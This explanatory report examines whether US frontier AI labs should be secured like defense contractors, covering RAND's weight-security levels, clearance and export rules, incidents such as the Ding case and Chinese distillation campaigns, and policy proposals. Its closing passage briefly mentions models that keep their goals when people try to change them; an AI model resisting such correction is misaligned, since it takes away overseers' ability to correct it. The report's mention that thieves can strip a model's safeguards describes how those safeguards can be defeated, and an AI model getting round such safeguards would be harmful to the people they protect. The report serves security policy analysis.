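# Should Frontier AI Labs Be Secured Like Defense Contractors?

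## What defense contractors must do to protect secrets

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Defense contractors supply a military with weapons, software or services. In the United States, the two are subject to very different security rules. An engineer on a classified missile program needs the government's permission to see the drawings, works in government-approved rooms, and can expect federal inspections. A frontier lab mostly decides for itself how to guard its models, as commercial software firms do with their products.

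Officials, researchers and people inside frontier AI labs have argued since about 2023 over whether the government should change how the labs are secured. They worry about foreign intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, that have the money, skill and patience for a long operation. One proposal is to give the labs the duties that US defense contractors already carry: security-cleared staff and sites, limits on foreign ownership, cybersecurity rules, export controls and government inspection.

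### What a lab has that is worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The research organization RAND (2024) focused on them in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate, because they put everything expensive about a model into one set of files. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, but still needs computing power and a description of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that a thief can also remove the safeguards the lab trained into the model.

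Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models at lower cost. Thiergart considers them much harder to protect than weights, because one can be just a couple of lines of code. RAND made a similar point about model architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and which many researchers need to know to do their jobs.

Labs also hold unreleased models, which exist only on their own machines. Stealing one gives an attacker something that no customer can buy and no outsider can easily imitate. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how attackers can partly reconstruct a deployed model by distillation, which means training a smaller model to mimic the larger one's outputs. Distillation requires access to those outputs, which outsiders don't have for an unreleased model.

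Weights and know-how need different protection mainly because they differ in size. Frontier weights run to terabytes. If hardware caps a connection at one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte through it takes about eleven and a half days, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. A ten-line training trick would cross the same connection almost instantly, or an employee could memorize it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits can work without crippling legitimate use, but they are at least an option for weights. To protect know-how, a lab has to rely on choosing people carefully, telling each of them less, and watching for signs of trouble.

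### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by capability and asked what it would take to stop each group from stealing model weights. The resulting scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic staff training |
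| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a ban on devices near the weights; vetting of investors |
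| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and the labs largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed substantively about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

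AI Frontiers describes the attacker at the top of the scale as an organization of a thousand people or more, which might try to break in over the network, recruit lab staff and tamper with hardware in transit, all at once and for years. The defenses would resemble a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, the sealed and guarded type of building where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, told the publication that this would not mean moving a whole lab into a SCIF, since most work at a lab needs no direct access to the full weights. That reasoning holds for weights but applies less to algorithmic secrets, because the research staff at large need to know them.

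"Secured like a defense contractor" can mean quite different levels of security, depending on the contractor and the data. On RAND's scale, NIST SP 800-171, the cybersecurity standard for contractors' unclassified data, is one of the measures at SL3, the level for defending against criminals and insiders. Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence appears only at SL5.

### Clearances for companies and people

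Contractors have the heaviest duties when they have access to classified information, which the government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because disclosure could damage national security. These companies must follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program. The rules are Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

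A security clearance is a government decision that a person or a company site may handle classified information. The company's version is called a facility clearance. To get one, the company must exist under US law, operate on US territory and have a record of lawful dealing. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the head of its insider threat program must hold personal clearances. A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and can do so only for work that requires access to classified information.

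Employees need personnel clearances. The government investigates each candidate and keeps checking those it clears, and some agencies add a polygraph. Cleared employees must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they may see a document only if they have a "need to know", meaning their task requires the information in it. Contractors may request only as many clearances as the work requires and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Non-citizens are almost entirely excluded from this system. If a non-citizen has rare expertise that a contract urgently needs, and no suitable citizen is readily available, the government can grant a limited access authorization, which never covers Top Secret or intelligence information.

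If the government suspends or revokes an employee's clearance, the employer must cut off access immediately. The government can also invalidate the company's facility clearance, which stops it from bidding on or winning new classified contracts, though existing work may continue if the customer agrees. The more severe sanction is to revoke the facility clearance, after which the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. Either sanction would do serious harm to a firm that depends on classified contracts, but much less to a company that earns its money from commercial subscriptions.

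### Foreign owners

A company that seeks a facility clearance must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form and update the form when those ties change materially. Officials then decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning that a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. They consider loans, contracts and income from abroad as well as ownership.

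FOCI does not rule a company out. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has:

- For a shareholder with no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. It names the shareholder and certifies that the shareholder will have no access to classified information.
- For one with a right to a board seat but no control, the company can sign a security control agreement and appoint at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director.
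- An owner with control can keep a voice on the board, short of a majority, under a special security agreement. Access to the most sensitive categories then generally requires an official finding that it serves the national interest.
- Alternatively, an owner with control can hand its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved, through a voting trust or proxy agreement, and keep little more than the financial benefit.

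All of these remedies except the board resolution also require a meeting with government officials at least once a year and further paperwork, including a technology control plan, which sets out the company's rules on who may access controlled technology. The government invalidates a company's clearance if the company will not agree to a remedy, and revokes it if no remedy can remove the danger.

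### Cybersecurity for unclassified defense data

Much defense work involves no classified information but does involve drawings, test results and specifications that the government wants to keep from general view. The legal term for such material is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. It covers information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds and that a law or policy requires or allows to be protected. Contract clauses require companies to protect CUI by following NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on matters such as access control, logging and incident response.

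Who should check compliance is unsettled. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to grade contractors in tiers. Cummings (2026) notes in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that Level 2 tracks the NIST standard. Under the original timetable, described in Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*, contractors would assess themselves and upload their scores to a federal database from November 2025. From November 2026, many would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor to win a contract.

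The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of CMMC four months before it was due. Government research had suggested that it would drive many businesses out of defense work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). The underlying duties and the self-assessments stayed in force (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). During the pause, the department is relying on those self-assessments and on evaluations led by government staff (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). By late October, a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

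A contractor that lacks the required assessment can lose the contract. One that inflates its score also runs a legal risk, because a senior official has to affirm the result. An inaccurate affirmation can bring liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, according to the compliance guide ComplianceHub.Wiki. Even so, in the autumn of 2026 this part of the regime rested mainly on contractors' self-assessments. Holding AI labs to the defense standard for ordinary networks would, for now, largely mean letting them assess themselves too. The department paused because of the burden on small suppliers, which would be a weak argument for sparing the largest AI companies.

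### Export controls

Export controls apply to the technology itself, so they can bind a company that has never had a government contract. There are two main sets of rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, services and technical data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover a much wider range of goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. Whether a company needs a license under the EAR depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

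A company can break export law without sending anything abroad. If it shares controlled technology with a foreign person who is in the United States, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the country the person comes from. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. If the Commerce Department required a license to send a certain training method to China, a lab in San Francisco would need that license before it let a Chinese employee on a work visa read the code. The clearance rules instead refer to foreign nationals, whom the eCFR text defines as anyone who is not a US citizen or national. A permanent resident is therefore not a foreign person under export law but still cannot get an ordinary clearance.

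Companies usually decide for themselves which export controls cover their technology, and apply for licenses where they think they need them. The State and Commerce Departments review the applications and investigate suspected breaches, but they have no standing program of site inspections like the one for classified work. The penalties are harsher than any in the clearance system. Under both the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The departments can also impose civil fines and bar a company from exporting.

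Published information generally falls outside both sets of rules, but this exclusion does not cover unpublished weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Inspection

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees cleared companies for the Department of Defense and for other agencies that have signed up for its services. A company must accept DCSA's reviews to keep its facility clearance. Officials decide how often to conduct reviews based on risk. They usually give notice but may arrive unannounced, and they may examine employees and any area or container under the company's control.

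Between visits, the company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that the inspection took place and that the company corrected any problems it found. The company must report suspected espionage to the FBI. It must tell the security agency about damaging information on a cleared employee, suspicious approaches to staff, and any talks that could give a foreign interest control of the company. When classified information goes missing, the company must investigate and file a report that names the people mainly responsible.

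### Why most of this misses the labs

Suppose a lab develops a model with private money, on its own or rented servers, and does no government work. Its weights are not classified, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. They are not CUI either, because the definition excludes information that a private organization holds in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. Since the lab does no classified work, it has no facility clearance, and without one it is not subject to DCSA inspections or FOCI agreements. It could not volunteer for a clearance, because it would need a sponsor with classified work to offer.

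Some rules apply even to companies without defense contracts. Export controls cover any technology on the control lists and dealings with sanctioned countries and buyers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury Department, can review foreign purchases of US companies. In one field, nuclear weapons design, the law makes the knowledge itself secret. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design of atomic weapons, with no exception for private work. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI.

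A lab that signs a classified contract takes on the full set of duties, but only for the information that the contract involves. Those duties don't cover the weights on its commercial servers or the training methods that its researchers discuss every day. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) notes that the labs' own security promises are voluntary, and that a regime built on federal purchasing would bind only developers that choose to sell to the government. A duty to protect the labs' own secrets would need a new legal trigger.

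### Three meanings of "like defense contractors"

People who make this proposal can mean at least three things by it, and a lab could have any one without the others.

Equal technical strength means defenses as hard to break as those around military secrets. The security levels measure this strength, and a lab can pursue it without any change in the law. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give US labs the option of reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) within three years. A lab at that level would go beyond what most contractors do. AI Frontiers expects that a national AI project would need more security than most SCIFs have.

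Giving AI labs the same legal duties as defense contractors would mean binding rules, outside checks and penalties. These don't guarantee strong defenses. The CMMC pause shows that a contractor can meet every current cybersecurity duty and still reach no higher than SL3, a security level that RAND does not expect to stop a state attacker.

Securing labs like defense contractors could also mean bringing them equally close to the state. A contractor's main customer, the government, may also vet its staff, approve some of its directors and inspect its offices. Some of that contact can be voluntary. Mitch and colleagues describe an arrangement in which labs get access to government penetration testing and personnel vetting but remain free to choose their own security practices. Thiergart wants labs to have a contractor's defenses and much of its closeness to the government, but under different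 rules. She wants government and industry to build SL5 together, but considers the existing clearance process too slow for AI companies and strict compartmentalization too harmful to their research.

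## What states have taken from AI labs, and how well the labs are protected

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known losses are of other kinds. A hacker got into internal messages at OpenAI, an engineer at Google took plans for its AI supercomputers, and Chinese companies trained models on the outputs of American ones. The press has also reported a suspected Chinese informant close to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. US officials see a link to the Chinese state in every case except the OpenAI breach, but they have not publicly proved any.

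### Break-ins and accidental exposures

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about how the company's researchers design their models, but not model weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, which does not rule out government involvement. It is unclear how much the information would have helped a competitor.

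Later exposures were mostly accidents. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting unreleased models, lists three lapses at Anthropic that spring. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about a model, Mythos Preview, before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach the model.

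Using a model is very different from holding its weights, and neither account connects a state to any of these lapses. The lapses still help in judging how exposed the labs are, because a foreign intelligence service watching the same companies could have exploited them too.

### The engineer at Google

The case of Linwei Ding is the best documented, because it went to trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialized network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A company with these pages could build better machines for training models, but it would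 not have a trained model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then set up his own company in China. He pitched investors an AI supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied on his application to a Shanghai government talent program and on evidence that he meant to help two entities under Chinese government control. The FBI said his conviction was the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

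In August, less than seven months after Ding's conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Chhabria upheld the verdict on trade secrets. In his ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

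In October the State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities: Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the sanctions rest on a law against people who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. A thief can meet that test without working for a government, so the sanctions do not contradict the ruling. A court has established the theft, subject to the appeal, but found the evidence of a state connection too thin.

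### Copying models through their outputs

The largest known transfer of capability to China has involved no break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and hide their identities.

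There is good reason to believe the copying happened. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made the same accusation in an April memo. OpenAI and Anthropic told a House committee that they had detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. However, all the accusers are American, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

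In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, among the models it copied. Either the dates or the list must be imprecise. The original version of R1 came out in early 2025, so it cannot have learned from GPT-5. These discrepancies do not undermine the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's account of exactly which models DeepSeek copied for which of its own.

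The agencies' only claim about the state's role is that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web reads as awareness rather than direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. It adds that distillation is common in legitimate AI work, and that American labs face lawsuits from artists and publishers over their own training data. The firms' conduct broke the labs' terms of use, but calling it state espionage would go beyond the public evidence.

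The commercial damage may still be large, even though the copying does not take a lab's weights, training methods or unreleased models. The agencies say that it significantly shortened development times and cut costs, and that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data obtained this way. They also say that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. According to CyberScoop, Fable 5 was the most advanced model Anthropic sold when the advisory came out. A competitor can evidently train on a lab's newest product within months of its release.

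### The suspected informant near Nvidia's chief executive

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a senior executive at Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and was passing information to officials in Beijing. The newspaper said President Trump received a briefing on the findings and took no action.

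ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) reports Nvidia's reply that Huang speaks with thousands of customers' executives every year and that these contacts were not unusual. The company said it was confident that the government would tell it about anyone who threatened American industry. China's foreign ministry called the report baseless. Neither the executive nor Megaspeed answered ABC's request for comment.

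This case has the most direct alleged link to the Chinese state of the four, and the least public evidence. It rests on a newspaper's account of intelligence findings that outsiders cannot examine, and ABC's account does not identify any secret that reached Beijing. Nvidia is also a supplier to the frontier labs, not one of them. Its chief executive would know about chip supply and customers' plans, which may interest a foreign government as much as a technical document would. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators said in November they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, though some executives called the help one-sided.

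### What former officials told Congress

On July 21, three months before the Nvidia story, the House Intelligence Committee discussed spying on AI companies at a public hearing that covered more than AI. The committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing as part of a yearlong review of how threats have changed since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

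Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. He said the US had to rethink counterintelligence because government no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies had become targets and added that AI would change how agencies detect human spies.

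The testimony is evidence of what experienced people expect, but it added no new incidents. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) cites data on military aircraft and the distillation campaigns as examples of Chinese theft, and doesn't mention stolen weights. The former officials mainly wanted the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, which is different from putting new duties on the companies. Defense One also notes that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one in its orders on quantum computing.

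### Which contractor duties would have helped

A defense-style regime would have made the most difference in the Ding case. China Money Network describes him as a Chinese citizen, and the clearance rules exclude non-citizens almost entirely, so he would probably never have seen the files if they had been classified. But excluding nearly all non-citizens is a blunt way to stop one thief, and narrower duties might have worked as well. A need-to-know rule would have limited what he could open, and an insider threat program should notice an employee who spends most of a year copying documents while taking a second job with a foreign start-up. SL3 already includes such programs, and if the theft was as feeble as the judge found, good commercial security could have stopped it.

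Cybersecurity rules fit the OpenAI intrusion and the accidental exposures better than clearances do, because access controls, outside checks and tighter limits on third-party access address the weaknesses involved. A rule against discussing research on ordinary messaging systems would have protected OpenAI's secrets even after the hacker got in, but it would also have changed how the company's researchers talk to each other every day.

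The duties apply only loosely to the Nvidia case. Cleared companies must report suspicious contacts with their staff, but a chief executive who believes someone is an ordinary customer has nothing to report. If the intelligence findings are right, a warning from the government would have helped more.

Cleared staff and sealed sites do almost nothing against distillation, because the copier is a customer, or someone posing as one, and takes the product the lab sells. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend that labs detect abnormal use, share intelligence with other companies, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web objects to altering answers because wrongly suspected customers would get worse ones without knowing it.

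Even where the duties fit, they do not guarantee security. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave two examples in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and moving from them to others. Chinese state hackers also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, where applicants for security clearances had disclosed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

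### How well the labs are protected now

The most recent outside estimate, from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier labs at roughly SL3, a level not meant to stop states. The essay argues for tighter security and does not grade the labs individually. Its estimate is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and may be too high, since the essay also treats Anthropic's lapses in the spring of 2026 as signs of a low baseline.

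The companies' own documents suggest a similar level of security. According to the essay's summary, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a control that lets only approved software run, which RAND places at SL4. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, but it had not yet reached SL4 because it enforced the limit in the network instead of in hardware. Its published roadmap sets out the further security improvements it aims to make within about a year.

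In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches or is likely to reach the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company releases it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the details of those safeguards are vague or missing. The essay's main concern is models that stay inside the company. Some of these are more capable than anything on sale, and some are research versions without the usual safeguards, so a thief would gain more from them than from the public product.

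Older estimates are useful mainly as history. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. AI Frontiers noted that Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 said the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2", but warned that outsiders could not say exactly where each company stood. According to Legis1, an April 2025 Gladstone AI investigation called the labs "perilously vulnerable" to Chinese theft. If the 2024 and 2026 guesses are both about right, the labs have risen less than one level in two years, while the models they guard have become far more capable.

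### Why the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence

After years of warnings, nobody has shown that a frontier model has been stolen, but this doesn't settle how serious the danger is. Skeptics can cite the lack of a known case as a reason for doubt, and those who fear the worst can reply that a competent spy would leave no evidence.

The lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence that none has happened if such thefts usually stay hidden. Suppose a person starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen frontier weights. If four in five such thefts would never become public, hearing of none should lower the person's estimate that one has happened from 50% to about 44%. If only one in five would stay hidden, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

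Ladish thinks most successful state break-ins stay hidden. He points out that most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of break-ins. This shows that successful operations often go unreported, but some victims may have noticed and kept quiet, and the NSA may be better at hiding than its rivals. In 2024 he said he expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial AI secrets, but he gave no example.

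Thefts may also go unreported for ordinary reasons. Copying files leaves the originals in place, so a lab may not notice, and an attacker who can beat SL3 defenses may also be able to avoid being logged. A company that notices may keep quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors, and a government that finds out may do so to protect its sources. In the Nvidia case, if the reporting is accurate, officials had reached their conclusion and briefed the president before the public heard anything.

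The six Chinese firms behind the distillation campaigns probably did not have the weights of Claude or GPT, because a company that had them would have much less reason to send millions of disguised requests to the public versions. This is modest evidence that the weights have not been stolen, but an intelligence service might have them and keep them for its own use.

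## Who has proposed what since 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect the weights of unreleased models. Most people who have published proposals since then think that defending against state attackers requires more. They disagree about which of a defense contractor's duties the labs should take on, whether the government should enforce them, and who should pay.

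### Aschenbrenner's lockdown, June 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for a full regime in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. Superintelligence, which would far surpass people, could soon follow. He argued that the secrets behind such systems deserve at least as much protection as the plans for a stealth bomber, but that the labs were guarding them the way ordinary start-ups would.

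His first worry was algorithmic secrets. The labs were already working out the methods that he thought would lead to AGI, and he predicted that the key ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He estimated that keeping them secret could give American labs an advantage equal to 10 to 100 times more computing power. He expected model weights to matter more later. He most feared that China would steal a model able to do AI research by itself, then race to superintelligence and skip the safety precautions.

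To prevent this, he would have the leading labs accept these measures:

- Researchers would need security clearances and would work in sealed, guarded SCIFs. They would face regular integrity tests and constant monitoring, and would have much less freedom to leave.
- Data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and their physical security would match that of the most secure military bases. The machines that serve customers would need this as much as the ones that train models.
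- Running any code would require approval from more than one person.
- The NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defenses by trying to break in.

The clearances and SCIFs come from classified contracting, but the limits on leaving go beyond the clearance rules.

Aschenbrenner proposed phasing in these measures, but did not say who should pay for them. Labs could begin by copying quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The extreme measures would follow over the next couple of years, as Chinese espionage grew. He argued that only the government could supply these, because only it can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's experience. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably steal AGI weights if that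 were its top priority.

Aschenbrenner expected the objection that such security would slow research. He replied that if every American lab accepted a 10% slowdown, the country would still keep most of its lead, but would keep none if China stole everything. He also drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists then measured graphite wrongly, had nothing to check their result against and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their bomb project.

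### Security against terrorists but not superpowers, March 2025

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set a lower goal. They want labs to be able to stop well-funded terrorist groups, as well as employees who would release model weights out of conviction, but they consider security against the most capable states implausible.

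They argue that reaching that level could take years of extreme effort and that American labs would lose much of their workforce in the process. By their account, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies, and many of their colleagues would have trouble getting a clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

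Their other reason comes from their theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect great powers to sabotage a rival's project before it can gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and this threat discourages everyone from racing for one. A fortified American project would look like an attempt to escape the threat, and China might attack it before it was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing the weights to a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use the model and nobody could withdraw it.

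They still propose some duties. Companies would run insider threat programs, give employees access to weights only where their work requires it, and take simple precautions such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. The government would require penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. It would also loosen the laws limiting background checks on job applicants, and share what it knows about foreign hackers and about former lab employees it considers high security risks. The authors do not say who would pay.

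### The Gladstone report, April 2025

A month later Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI took the opposite view of China in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators.

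Much of their evidence comes from unnamed sources. During an earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. He said the company left both unfixed for months after staff reported them.

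Harris and Harris also worry about sabotage, which RAND's security levels mostly don't cover. Former special forces operators who toured a large data center with them described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. Protecting against such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Some of their recommendations could start at once. The government would send labs regular threat intelligence, and the NSA would work directly with every frontier lab to improve its defenses. Stricter requirements would apply to a possible national superintelligence project, which they plan for without settling its exact form. Its staff would have to disclose their travel history and where their relatives live, accept monitoring of their communications, and hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. New data centers would be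 built far from cities, with guards and technicians who had passed equally strict checks.

Harris and Harris propose faster background checks by private firms rather than a copy of the existing clearance system, which their interviewees called too slow and poorly informed. An executive order would let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results. The proposal would also greatly expand the use of limited access authorizations for non-citizens, because many of the best researchers come from abroad.

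Under their plan the Department of Energy would probably supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the labs did the research. The government would pay for those three functions. Private investors would keep funding the models and earn a return on any that the project could sell safely. Harris and Harris doubt that taxpayers could fund everything, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

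### The White House plan and a call for military-grade security, summer 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), commits the government to removing regulations that burden AI companies. It relies on cooperation for security, directing the defense and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to help leading developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

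Mondaq's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan creates no new laws or mandates. Labs may therefore decline the help it offers. LawAI, a legal think tank, still welcomed the plan's emphasis on physical security and cybersecurity at frontier labs and cited Aschenbrenner's warning about theft.

Two weeks later Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, called this light touch dangerously inadequate. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposed duties that rise with the danger of the model:

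- Developers of low-risk models would face no regulation beyond minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information about them and evaluate their safety. The state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms.
- High-risk models would need data centers that the government audits, and staff with federal vetting and clearances. A new classification system would make the models, and the methods for building them, state secrets.

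The new classification system would supply the legal trigger that current law lacks for privately developed models. A White House task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between the tiers. It would consider how independently a model can plan and act, whether it keeps its goals when people try to change them, and whether it has military uses.

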